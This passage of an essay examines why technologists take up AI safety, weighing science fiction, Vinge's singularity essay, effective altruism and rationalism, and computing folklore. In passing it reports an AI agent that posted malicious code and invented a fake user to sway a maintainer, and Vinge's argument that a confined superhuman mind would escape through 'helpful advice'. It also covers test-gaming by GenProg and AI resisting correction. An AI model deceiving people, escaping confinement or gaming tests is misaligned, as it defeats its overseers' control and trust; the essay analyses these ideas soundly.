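# Why technologists take up AI safety

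## The question and the kinds of answer

Some of the people who have done most to build artificial intelligence (AI) also think it may escape human control and do enormous harm, even causing human extinction. Engineers in other industries rarely warn that their product may kill everyone, and writers who have tried to explain the difference disagree about where the worry comes from. Some point to the science fiction and computing culture that many technologists grew up with (a technologist here is anyone who builds, funds or directs computing technology, including AI researchers and company founders). Others point to a handful of movements with their own texts, money and organisations. Still others attribute the worry to what people have seen AI systems do, or to what they gain by sounding the alarm.

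One recent example is Paul Christiano, who gave the second annual Hinton Lectures, three evenings of public talks on AI safety, in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for foundational work on AI, hosted them. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Scott, 2026) reports that Christiano was an early researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and helped introduce the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which made modern chatbots possible. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began the lectures by announcing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would control what happens on Earth, and that a person who wanted to stop them would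 have about as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the odds at roughly even if development continues as fast as possible.

Hinton told the same audience that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at almost all mental work). Field (2026) adds in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton had spent his career assuming that machines cleverer than people would be a good thing. On a podcast published a week after the first lecture, Christiano said that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen. The figures are personal judgements, and other well-informed people would put them much lower, but they come from someone who helps oversee one of the companies in the race.

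### Whose worry, and about what

"AI safety" has a wide and a narrow meaning. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe a Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, and a Catastrophic Conception, on which the field exclusively or mainly concerns catastrophes from future systems. They find that many researchers say they hold the wide view but work by the narrow one, and they argue that the wide view is better because it includes bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy. They may well be right about how to organise a discipline. But a programmer's dislike of a biased hiring tool needs no special explanation. The puzzle is why technologists take up the narrow worry, which is about loss of human control over very capable systems and the existential risk (a risk of human extinction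 or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) that might follow.

Much of the commentary also conflates different groups of people. Founders of AI companies are few and conspicuous. They are the usual target of the charge, made in Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. People who work full-time on AI safety are a separate group with their own institutions, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how they built an intellectual ecosystem apart from academia. AI researchers at large are far more numerous than either group, and most work on other problems. Some people don't fit neatly into one group. Christiano is a safety researcher with a seat on a company's governing board, while Hinton spent most of his career as an AI researcher with no special connection to safety work.

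Evidence about one group may be worthless for another. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, observe that four very rich men, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman, have all said they like the novelist Iain M. Banks. This doesn't show what a machine-learning professor in Montreal read as a teenager, or whether that reading made any difference.

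"Taking up" AI safety is an equally loose phrase. It can mean having heard of the idea, finding it plausible, changing career because of it, or giving money to it, and people do some of these without the others. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had heard of the idea when he denounced its advocates as a "cult" in 2023, as the political scientist Henry Farrell recalls in *The Singularity is Nigh!*. People who find it plausible may do no more than sign a letter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, count more than 30,000 signatories, few of whom can have changed jobs over it. Donors can fund the work without doing it themselves. The Good Ventures foundation,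 for example, gave US$700,000 to support Hinton's safety work, as the University of Toronto announced in *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026).

Much of the disagreement over the explanations seems to come from neglecting these differences. Growing up with robot stories might make a technologist more willing to listen when someone raises the danger of AI. It is much less likely to explain why that technologist resigned from a good job five years later, since changing careers usually requires a vacancy, a salary and an acquaintance who has already made the move.

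### The movements

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed present human limits, such as those on lifespan, intelligence or the senses. Globaia dates the word to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s. Its early organised form was Extropianism, a libertarian and optimistic branch that gathered around a magazine and a mailing list from then on. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist who is now a severe critic of all these movements, writes in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Extropianism has mostly merged into its successors.

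Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, was a veteran of the Extropian circle. The rationalist community formed around his writing and LessWrong, the website he founded in 2009. Members of the community want to reason better, mainly by using probability theory and decision theory, and have always treated the danger from AI as a central subject.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It was already under way by the early 2010s, when, according to Torres, some members began to dwell on how many people might live in the distant future. This led to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Effective altruists need not be longtermists, and large EA funders pay for work to help people alive today as well as work on existential risk.

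Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is the youngest of these movements and became widely known in 2023. Its adherents want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose AI safety campaigners. Farrell traces the name to a former Google engineer who posted as Based Beff Jezos and called the movement a "meta-religion". The movement is a useful control case because many accelerationists have read the same things as the people they attack and share their expectations.

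Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru treat seven ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, as one bundle under the acronym TESCREAL. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan cautions that people can share the premises of a debate without sharing each other's beliefs. This applies to any argument that infers people's beliefs from the group they belong to. American Republicans and Democrats both take elections for granted, for example, and an effective altruist can accept the case for AI safety without accepting transhumanism.

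### Four explanations

The shared-background explanation is that growing up with science fiction and computing culture made technologists receptive to AI safety before anyone tried to recruit them. Farrell's version begins with Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. Vinge argued in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would probably arrive within three decades and bring on the singularity, the point after which machine intelligence makes the human future unpredictable. Farrell regards both AI enthusiasts and those who fear AI as accidental by-products of science fiction. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he and the statistician Cosma Shalizi add that many of the people who created and funded modern generative AI "bought heavily into this mythology". An advantage of this explanation is that it would also cover technologists who belong to no movement but can easily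 imagine a machine turning on its makers, and would account for the vocabulary that optimists and pessimists share. Its obvious weakness is that a great many people read the same books and do not worry at all.

The movement explanation holds that identifiable organisations, texts and donors brought technologists to AI safety. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that the field is founded on ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. They describe how overlapping communities sustain it through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Money also mattered, especially in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to such causes shortly before his exchange went bankrupt. Salon (2024) extends the argument to the companies, whose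 founders and early funders included people who feared the technology. The movement explanation accounts for timing and careers better than shared background does, because one can establish when a website opened or who paid a salary. It is less able to explain Hinton, who began to speak out in earnest only in 2023, after decades of work on neural networks.

Two other explanations compete with both of these. The first is that people who work closely with AI systems may worry because of how those systems behave. Christiano's evidence in Toronto included a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an AI agent posted malicious code to a software project, then invented a fake user to win over its maintainer. The second is self-interest. Bristow and colleagues list ways that talk of extinction can benefit a technology company, such as making its product sound powerful, attracting staff and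 investors, and encouraging rules that weigh most heavily on smaller competitors.

### Selection, influence and distant causes

Suppose that the members of a running club are fitter than their neighbours. Fit people may be more likely to join, which is selection, or the weekly training may make members fit, which is influence. Usually both happen, and a single measurement of everyone's fitness cannot separate them. Suppose also that one member, whose father ran marathons, joined because a colleague invited her. The colleague and the club were the channel through which she came to running. Her father was a more distant cause, who perhaps made her more likely to accept the invitation. If either had been missing, she might not have taken up running.

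The evidence on AI safety has the same ambiguities. Ahmed and colleagues open with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject), follows the online forums and chooses a career in reducing risks from AI. Each step seems to influence her, but selection is also involved, because she was already interested in the ethics of the technology and went looking for like-minded people. If a survey finds that people in AI safety have read more science fiction than other engineers, the books may have led them to the field, the field may appeal to people who like such books, or colleagues may have recommended the books after they arrived.

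Two explanations can also both be correct when one gives a distant cause and the other a channel. Farrell derives the whole dispute from science fiction, but a few paragraphs later he writes that rationalism explains why AI pioneers became obsessed with existential risk. These claims are consistent if Vinge's ideas shaped Yudkowsky and Yudkowsky's movement reached the founders. According to Lawfare, the science writer Adam Becker likewise traces these ideas to a mixture of science fiction and analytic philosophy.

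But people are more likely to report one kind of cause than the other. If asked why she took up running, the runner will probably name her colleague. Similarly, people who describe how they came to AI safety will tend to name a book, a friend or a course, and to under-report the novels of their childhood. This gives the shared-background explanation little support, since it is easy to posit a cause that nobody remembers. Its defenders need to show that, among technologists who met the same arguments through the same channel, those with the background accepted them more often than those without it.

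### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

The genetic fallacy is inferring that a belief is true or false simply from how people came to hold it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of how benzene behaves. Similarly, AI might be dangerous even if everyone who worries about it got the worry from a book.

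Farrell and Shalizi come close to treating an idea's age as evidence against it when they call it a scandal that a dream of the 1990s still shapes debate, and when they stress that the myths are at least twenty years older than the large language models that now seem to embody them. But a prediction made before the technology existed may just be a good prediction. They also argue that it is a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and that such models are better understood as social technologies, comparable to markets and bureaucracies. This argument does bear on whether the prediction is true, because it can be tested against what AI systems do, while Vinge's publication dates are not evidence either way. The agent with the fake user is hard to reconcile with it. Bristow and colleagues make a related point about communities, that a field with objectionable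 origins can develop in valuable directions and one with good origins can develop in objectionable ones.

The origin of a belief matters when someone offers the belief as evidence. "Even the people who build it are afraid" is an appeal to testimony, and testimony deserves weight only to the extent that the witnesses would have believed something else if the facts were different. If technologists would fear AI whatever it was like, because of their reading, their friends or their share options, then their fear is poor evidence that AI is dangerous, though they may still be right. The number of people who share a belief can mislead for the same reason. A thousand researchers who reached a conclusion separately provide much stronger evidence than a thousand who took it from one book.

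Doubts about a view based on its origins or its holders' motives have to apply to the unworried as well. If Farrell is right that both camps descend from science fiction, that is as much a reason to doubt the accelerationist's confidence as Christiano's alarm. And while a founder may have a motive to advertise the danger, an investor whose fund profits from rapid development has a motive to believe it isn't real.

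## Science fiction as a common starting point

Stories about machines that outgrow their makers are older than the electronic computer. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people depend on a single machine for everything and die when it breaks down. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers wipe out humanity, is the source of the word "robot", as Bender (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence*. John McCarthy and his colleagues coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" decades later as a name for their 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. Anyone who has gone into AI since then could have encountered dangerous machines in fiction before writing any code.

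### How a story could become a worry

In the strongest version of the shared-background explanation, a child encounters a machine cleverer than its builders in a novel or film. Because the child is young and the story is exciting, the idea never seems as absurd as it does to an adult who first hears it at a conference. The child grows up to be a programmer and works with people who read the same books, so they can discuss the idea without having to explain it first. The books are also part of the reason these people chose computing, so readers are concentrated in the one trade that might build such a machine. When somebody argues in earnest that AI could escape human control, they already understand the claim and don't find it silly.

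The idea of a godlike computer was certainly in circulation by the 1980s. Farrell (2023), in *What OpenAI shares with Scientology*, recalls that as early as 1987 the critic Dave Langford was complaining about a worn-out plot in which someone asks the ultimate computer the ultimate question and it answers, "Yes, now there is a God!" There is also some evidence that technologists read science fiction when young. Nautilus introduces a set of interviews with science fiction authors by claiming that almost every technology billionaire was influenced by a novel they read as a teenager. For Bill Gates it was Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land*, and for Google's co-founder Sergey Brin it was Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*.

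Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, used this common vocabulary when he told an audience at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that people will look back and realise "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity now". He evidently expected his listeners to know Vinge's word "singularity". Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, mentions the nervous jokes AI researchers make about creating Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Such jokes let researchers bring up extinction at work without having to defend the idea.

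There is less evidence that stories draw people into the field. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, cites college courses that use science fiction to introduce AI and computer science. These courses show that some teachers think science fiction appeals to their students, but not that the students would have studied something else without it. Interviews and surveys could show whether scientists themselves report such an influence.

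Grba, an artist and researcher hostile to most speculation about AI, also argues that enjoyable stories about fantastic technology give young readers a wish that they try to fulfil as adults. He says the stories also "sweeten" certain concepts, so that engineers neglect the alternatives and accept these concepts whether or not they are valid. Engineers could plausibly become receptive to an idea like superintelligence in this way. But Grba supports his argument mainly by citing other critics, and he also criticizes the poor prose of science fiction, which has no bearing on whether the stories influenced anyone.

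His account shares the main difficulty with explanations based on science fiction. A reader who wants to make the machine in the story has a reason to build AI, but it is much less clear that he has a reason to fear it. The usual examples of the genre's influence also show it inspiring people to build technology, not to make it safe. The novelist Cory Doctorow told Nautilus that the example everyone cites is the flip phone, whose designers were inspired by the props on *Star Trek*.

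### Vinge's essay

The best answer to this difficulty is a text that combines the hope and the fear, Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge, who taught in the mathematical sciences department of San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, presented it in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored with the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, his notes for a lecture to a computing conference, he dates the idea to an opinion piece he wrote for *Omni* magazine in January 1983, ten years before the symposium.

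The argument starts from computer hardware, which had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades. Vinge's thirty-year forecast rested largely on that trend, and he added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it might come about:

- computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large networks, together with their users, might do the same;
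- the link between a person and a computer might become so close that the person counted as superhuman;
- biologists might improve the human brain.

In the runaway process Vinge called the singularity, whichever new intelligence came first would take over invention, including the invention of still better minds, and each round would take less time than the one before.

Much of the rest concerns control, and Vinge is pessimistic about it. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, had proposed that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge argues against confinement by asking the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could do a year of thinking in what felt to the masters like about half a minute. He argues that the prisoner would eventually come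 up with "helpful advice" that also let them escape.

His objection to rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics is economic. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version. He thinks competition would also defeat legal bans, which merely ensure that someone else gets the technology first. He lists the physical extinction of the human race among the possible results and says it may not be the most frightening.

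These are recognisably the concerns of AI safety, and Vinge supports them with arguments. A reader can dispute whether a fast mind would manage to escape, or whether safe machines must be less capable, without having any view about robots in films. Yet Vinge also calls Asimov's vision of obedient machines a wonderful dream and imagines a universe "filled with benevolent gods", adding that he might wish to become one of them.

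Vinge was both a novelist and a teacher of computing, which matters to the case. His bibliography lists stories from the magazine *Analog* alongside a paper from a journal of biomedical engineering. He thanks a colleague at Sun Microsystems for discussing the draft, and the roboticist Hans Moravec kept a copy of the paper, under the title *Technological Singularity*, on his pages at Carnegie Mellon University. Without his standing in computing, Vinge would probably not have found these readers, and if he had not also written fiction, he might not have thought to consult novelists. He reported that they may have been the first to feel the effect. Writers who try to work out in detail what technology will do had begun to see "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations soon led to something they could not describe.

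That remark complicates the shared-background explanation. According to Vinge, the writers ran into the problem because they were following the technology. He takes his estimate of the hardware from Moravec and his account of self-improving machines from the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good called the first "ultraintelligent" machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. So the idea appeared in a scholarly volume before most of today's founders were born. But Good himself adds, right after that passage, that the point is seldom made outside science fiction and that it is sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously.

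### Farrell's two sects

In a 2023 article for The Economist, Farrell calls AI's optimists and pessimists alike "accidental by-products of science fiction" and treats Vinge's essay as their common source. Its influence reached the optimists through the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who gave 2045 as the date of the singularity and promised immortality in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. It reached the pessimists through Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Vinge influenced deeply. The two sides almost entirely agree that a superintelligence is coming, but they disagree about what it would do to us.

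Farrell treats science fiction as a distant cause of how the founders of AI companies think, and rationalism as the channel through which it reached them. In the essay on OpenAI and Scientology, he calls science fiction "the gateway drug" but says it can't really take the blame for what came later. He writes that the founders think about their technology in terms they "borrowed wholesale" from Yudkowsky and his circle. Rationalism seems more necessary to this account than science fiction. If Vinge had written nothing, Yudkowsky could have started from Good's paper and reached much the same place, but on Farrell's account it is hard to see how the fear would have got from Vinge's 1993 symposium paper to the founders of OpenAI without the rationalists.

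Farrell also says that only a small minority of science fiction writers believe in the singularity, and that most are sceptics who find a superhuman machine useful for generating plots. This counts against any simple version of the explanation, because if exposure to these stories were enough to produce the belief, the people who write them should be the most convinced of all. Charles Stross, whose novel *Accelerando* is about a singularity, told Nautilus that AI has become the centrepiece of "a secular apocalyptic religion", and that he regrets not having stressed how terrible the outcome in his book is for humanity. Farrell answers that readers outside the genre don't separate the fiction from the faith the way its writers do. That may be right, but it means the belief depends in good part on what readers bring to the book.

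Farrell and Shalizi return to the subject in their 2026 essay *AI as Social Technology*, which opens with the claim that today's debates about AI "grow out of 1990s science fiction". They say that the people who created and funded generative AI built business strategies around the myth of the singularity. To explain why the founders took up the myth, they cite only "complicated social and cultural reasons" and refer the reader to Adam Becker's book on Silicon Valley.

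Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, an otherwise friendly reply, points out this gap. It also raises the good question of why only the independent machine, one of Vinge's four routes, survived in the popular idea of the singularity. In two of the other routes people become superhuman, and in the third they are part of the network that wakes up.

Compact gives a Marxist explanation for why one part of the fiction lasted. It argues that people under capitalism tend to see the products of human labour as independent powers, so they prefer the version of the story in which the machine acts by itself. It seems at least as likely that people revised the story because computers improved much faster than brain implants or the human genome did, which would also be a cause outside the fiction.

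### What the founders say they read

Several people who run AI companies say that science fiction shaped them, and the author they name most often is Iain M. Banks. His Culture novels describe a society of great abundance in which vastly superior AIs called Minds look after everybody. Boucher and McAvan have collected the statements. Hassabis has called the novels "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI future" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people in every area). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that "the Culture's values are a winning strategy". Elon Musk described himself in 2018 as a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", and he has named SpaceX's landing platforms after Banks's starships.

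The evidence about Sam Altman of OpenAI is weaker. Boucher and McAvan's abstract lists him among the declared admirers of Banks, but their article reports only that commentators associate OpenAI's vision with the Culture. Altman did invoke *Her*, a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with an AI, when he introduced a new model of ChatGPT. Finn finds this baffling because he considers the film dystopian.

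Musk's boyhood reading is better documented. According to *The Atlantic*'s review of a new book by the historian Jill Lepore, which appeared in Chinese on 凤凰网 as *《大西洋月刊》：马斯克、蒂尔 、阿尔特曼如何误读了科幻小说* (2026), he read Asimov's *Foundation* novels at ten. In them, a mathematician foresees a dark age of thirty thousand years and founds a colony to shorten it to one thousand. At twelve or thirteen he read *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comedy in which a computer works for millions of years on the ultimate answer and produces the number 42. Musk says it taught him that framing the right question is often harder than answering it.

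Recollections like these are weak evidence, because famous people have reasons to claim literary inspiration for their ambitions. The novelist N. K. Jemisin told Nautilus that she doubts science fiction has influenced the billionaires at all, and thinks they claim it has because it makes them seem clever. She also thinks that people who blame a book for their choices are dodging responsibility for them. Scholars of the genre have raised similar suspicions. Rubin (2026), in *The Looting of Science Fiction*, recommends an essay of the same name in which Ali Rıza Taşkale accuses technology magnates of imposing their own politics on the stories that supposedly inspired them. Campbell (2026), in *Summer 2026*, an editorial for a journal of science fiction research, thinks the magnates miss the point of the books so thoroughly that it must be deliberate.

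Boucher and McAvan take a middle position. They treat the Culture novels as "ideological readymades", stories available to anyone who needs to justify a plan or describe where it leads, rather than as a strictly determining influence. They are particularly interested in Special Circumstances, the Culture's dirty-tricks department, which does wrong for the sake of a greater good. An executive who expects AI to cause upheaval before it brings abundance might well find that idea appealing.

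One piece of evidence was recorded too early to be shaped by hindsight. When Jeff Bezos graduated from high school in 1982, a local newspaper reported that he wanted to build hotels, amusement parks and colonies in orbit for two or three million people. According to 凤凰网, he had spent the fourth grade watching *Star Trek* and making cardboard phasers after school. Bezos had no company to promote at the time, and he later founded one that builds rockets. This is about as good as biographical evidence of the genre's influence gets, but it concerns space travel rather than AI safety.

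Banks, the founders' favourite author, is also a problem for the explanation. If his novels shaped their expectations of AI, the founders should be calm about it, since his AIs, the Minds, are kind and his humans are safe and happy. The journalist Timothy Cross, whom Boucher and McAvan quote, called the series "a reassuring tonic" for technology leaders who doubt themselves. Someone who got their picture of superintelligence from these novels would be eager to build it, and any fear of it would have to come from somewhere else.

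### Lepore and the charge of bad reading

Lepore's *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (August 2026) is the fullest recent attempt to connect Silicon Valley's conduct with its reading. She defines the artificial state as "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations". The book's first half traces how governments came to depend on counting and computing. In the second half she turns to science fiction and accuses Silicon Valley's billionaires of "reading cautionary tales as instruction manuals". Szalai (2026), in *Rule by automation*, quotes her description of Musk's favourite book as "an eviscerating indictment of imperialism, the uber-rich and unregulated capitalism". In Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of 'the artificial state'*, Lepore says many powerful readers seem to have found in it a fantasy of machines deciding how people live.

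Lepore also objects to what these men chose to read. In the Scientific American interview *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she says that they like Heinlein and Asimov, with their rockets and robots, and never read Octavia Butler or Ursula Le Guin. She recommends Ted Chiang's interpretation of the robot apocalypse. In a thought experiment of Nick Bostrom's, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible kills everybody, because people are in the way and contain useful minerals. Chiang says the modern corporation already pursues a single goal without pity or remorse. Lepore concludes that there is no particular reason to expect real robots to behave like this, except that people who run such corporations are programming them.

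The idea that technologists missed the warnings in science fiction may help explain why the founders build what they build, though Szalai is right to wonder whether better reading would have changed anything. "Or maybe Musk simply doesn't care", she writes. But the idea doesn't explain why technologists worry about AI, since warnings they missed can't be what frightened them.

Musk, Lepore's main example, doesn't fit the charge very well either. He may have overlooked other things in his reading, but he did notice that the machines might be dangerous. Farrell recounts that Musk helped to found OpenAI as a non-profit so that it would face the dangers of AI, and in 2023 Musk told the British government's AI summit that hostile AI would need an "off switch".

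Two complaints about how technologists read science fiction may have become mixed up. One is that they ignore the warning and build the thing anyway, and the other is that they take the warning too literally. Doctorow makes the second complaint to Nautilus, comparing people who treat stories about AI as forecasts to someone who sets out to find Plato's actual cave. Chiang sees the killer robot as a symbol of something in our own society, while someone who works on AI safety sees it as a crude picture of a machine that might exist. On this view, worried technologists took the warning about machines at face value and paid less attention to the warning about the machines' owners.

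Readers who take the story literally can still be right, whatever it was originally about. Chiang's version isn't very comforting either, since an AI that acted like a ruthless corporation because one had made it would still be dangerous.

### Can a warning explain the wish for safety?

Some writers have long thought that frightening stories make people careful. In *The Ghost in the Machine*, Kavenna cites Ray Bradbury's view that science fiction exists partly to prevent the futures it describes, and that Orwell made the world of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* less likely by imagining it so vividly. The novelist David Brin told *Nautilus* that retired military officers credit films such as *Dr. Strangelove*, *Fail-Safe* and *WarGames* with prompting changes that helped prevent an accidental war.

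If Brin is right, this is the precedent that the shared-background explanation needs, because the people who changed their behaviour operated the weapons. But his account is second-hand, and he has an interest in the answer. The officers also already knew that nuclear missiles existed and what they did, so a film could draw their attention to a particular way things could go wrong, whereas until recently a programmer who watched *The Terminator* had no comparable machine to work with.

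Tens of millions of people have watched Skynet destroy civilisation in the Terminator films, and very few of them took up AI safety, so seeing the films can't by itself explain why some technologists did. Technologists may differ from other viewers in believing that such a machine is possible and that people like themselves could make it. A programmer who thinks that minds are a kind of computation, and who has watched computers become a thousand times faster, has more trouble forgetting about Skynet than an accountant does. If so, the effect of the warning depends on knowledge and convictions that came from computing.

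People in AI safety mostly worry about an indifferent machine that pursues some objective too well, or one that its makers cannot confine. Few expect a machine that hates us, which is the usual kind in films. Grba thinks this kind of speculation is full of science fiction, but also says that Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, one of the best-known books on the danger, mainly extrapolates from AI programs that optimise for fixed objectives. Russell's premise therefore comes from how engineers write software.

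The defender's best reply is that the objection separates hope for advanced AI from fear of it, while the story encourages both. If someone accepts from Vinge, or from novels, that machines will one day far exceed us, the stakes are enormous in both directions, and it is natural to want the good outcome and dread the bad one. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) describes this as a single vision in which glory awaits us if the AI is subservient to human needs and extinction if it isn't. Someone who read Banks as a boy and longs for the Culture has a strong reason to care whether the Minds turn out to be benevolent. OpenAI's founders wrote in their first manifesto, which Farrell quotes, that the good human-level AI might do and the harm it might do if people built it badly or misused it were both too large to picture.

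This reply shows that the same reading can lead to both attitudes, and it fits people like Musk better than Lepore's account does. But a story that encourages hope and fear equally can't explain why one reader founds a company, another campaigns to stop it, and a third, such as an effective accelerationist, wants it to go faster. At most, it can explain why they all think the question is worth arguing about.

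Even that much is unproven. Lepore starts with people who became rich and powerful in technology and looks back at what they read, as do Boucher and McAvan. They don't compare these people with others who read Banks and Asimov at the same age but went into unrelated professions, or with AI researchers who never cared for science fiction but are worried about AI anyway.

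## Computing culture and its own warnings about machines

Programmers can learn to distrust powerful machines without reading novels, because computing has its own folklore about programs that follow their instructions with terrible results. For decades it has also had its own slang, mailing lists and taste in books. If working in computing disposes people to worry about AI, we would expect some of the field's older members to have worried too, and several famous ones did, long before there was an organised movement.

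### The literal-minded machine

Suppose a programmer tests a routine for sorting lists of numbers by checking that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. Given 3, 1, 2, a correct routine returns 1, 2, 3 and passes. But a routine that always returns an empty list also passes, since an empty list has no numbers out of order, and so does one that always returns 7, 7, 7. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain exactly the numbers that went in, because no person sorting a list would think of deleting it.

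GenProg is a program that repairs other programs by trying many small changes and keeping those that pass more tests. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting routine, with tests that checked only whether the output was in order. The "repaired" routine returned an empty list every time. The tests scored both an empty list and a working sort as correct, and GenProg's search reached the empty list first.

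The AI safety argument starts from the same problem, that people can rarely write down everything they want. The objective they give a machine is therefore a stand-in for the real one. A more powerful search covers more possibilities, so it is more likely to find solutions that satisfy the stand-in in ways nobody thought to rule out. This does little harm when a sorting routine returns an empty list, because the programmer sees the result and adds the missing requirement. It is more alarming if the machine acts in the world faster than people can follow and can foresee that someone will try to correct it. Correction would leave its present objective less well fulfilled, so a machine that pursued that objective competently would have a reason to prevent it.

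Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had made most of this argument by 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of unsellable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concludes that we had better be quite sure "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really desire. People lose control of the factory because they are too slow, and the machine does nothing to stop them. He comes closest to describing a machine that resists when he remarks that complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together. His example is the clever Greek slave who must often have dominated his Roman master.

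Programmers know the early steps of this argument from daily work, which probably makes them quicker than most people to accept it. Their slang contains many examples. The Jargon File, a glossary begun by programmers at Stanford and MIT in the 1970s, has an entry for "sorcerer's apprentice mode", a fault in which each message a program receives makes it send several more. It also lists "DWIM", short for "do what I mean", a feature people wish computers had. Warren Teitelman built one. According to the Jargon File, a colleague at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto then typed a command to delete his backup files. He had none, so the program interpreted the command as a request to delete all his files, and began to do so.

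Today's language models are far better than Teitelman's program at guessing what people mean. But their developers train them partly by rewarding high scores, so a model can still learn to score well in ways that don't serve the purpose behind the score.

Working with machines that follow instructions literally can also be reassuring. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls a cliché from early computing symposia that a computer will do only what its programmers tell it to, except when it goes wrong. Anyone who believes this will conclude that the programmers are still in charge. Wiener thought this attitude so common and so mistaken that he attacked it at the start of his article. Programmers whose software crashes often also have more reason than most people to doubt that software will take over the world. To expect bugs to lead to catastrophe, they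 would also have to believe that machines will become very capable, which they don't learn from fixing bugs.

### What the profession worried about

People in computing had a tradition of publicly raising concerns about their own products well before the term "AI safety" came into use. In August 1985 Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, started the RISKS Digest, an online forum where readers reported and discussed harm caused by computers. A typical subject was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software gave several patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s, some of them fatal.

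Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which was slightly older, grew out of a discussion that staff at the same Xerox centre began in 1981 because they feared nuclear war. The year before, a faulty chip had caused American warning displays to show Soviet missiles that did not exist. CPSR became best known for opposing the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. Its members argued that nobody could trust such a huge program to work the first time, because only a real attack could test it properly.

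Wiener had raised a similar difficulty about a machine that learned to run a war. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to teach it would probably wipe out humanity, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival. This is the same problem as in the sorting example, with much higher stakes. CPSR, by contrast, usually complained that the software would be full of mistakes and that officials would rely on it anyway.

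People in this tradition expected programs to be stupid and fragile. They wanted to keep programs out of places where a failure could kill, and to make sure that a human could overrule them. AI safety researchers, by contrast, worry about a system that works extremely well, and they doubt that a human could keep overruling it. Even computer scientists who wrote about AI usually had other concerns. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, Rosenberg (1988) examines expert systems, image processing, robotics and language understanding for social problems and possible misuse as they reach the workplace and the market.

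All this is a problem for the view that programmers' habits of mind lead them to AI safety. Regular readers of the RISKS Digest must have known more than almost anyone about how software defeats its purpose, yet they mostly asked for better engineering and less misplaced trust. Still, the tradition made it respectable for engineers to say in public that their own industry's products could kill people, which may have helped people who later worried about AI.

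### Hackers and their lists

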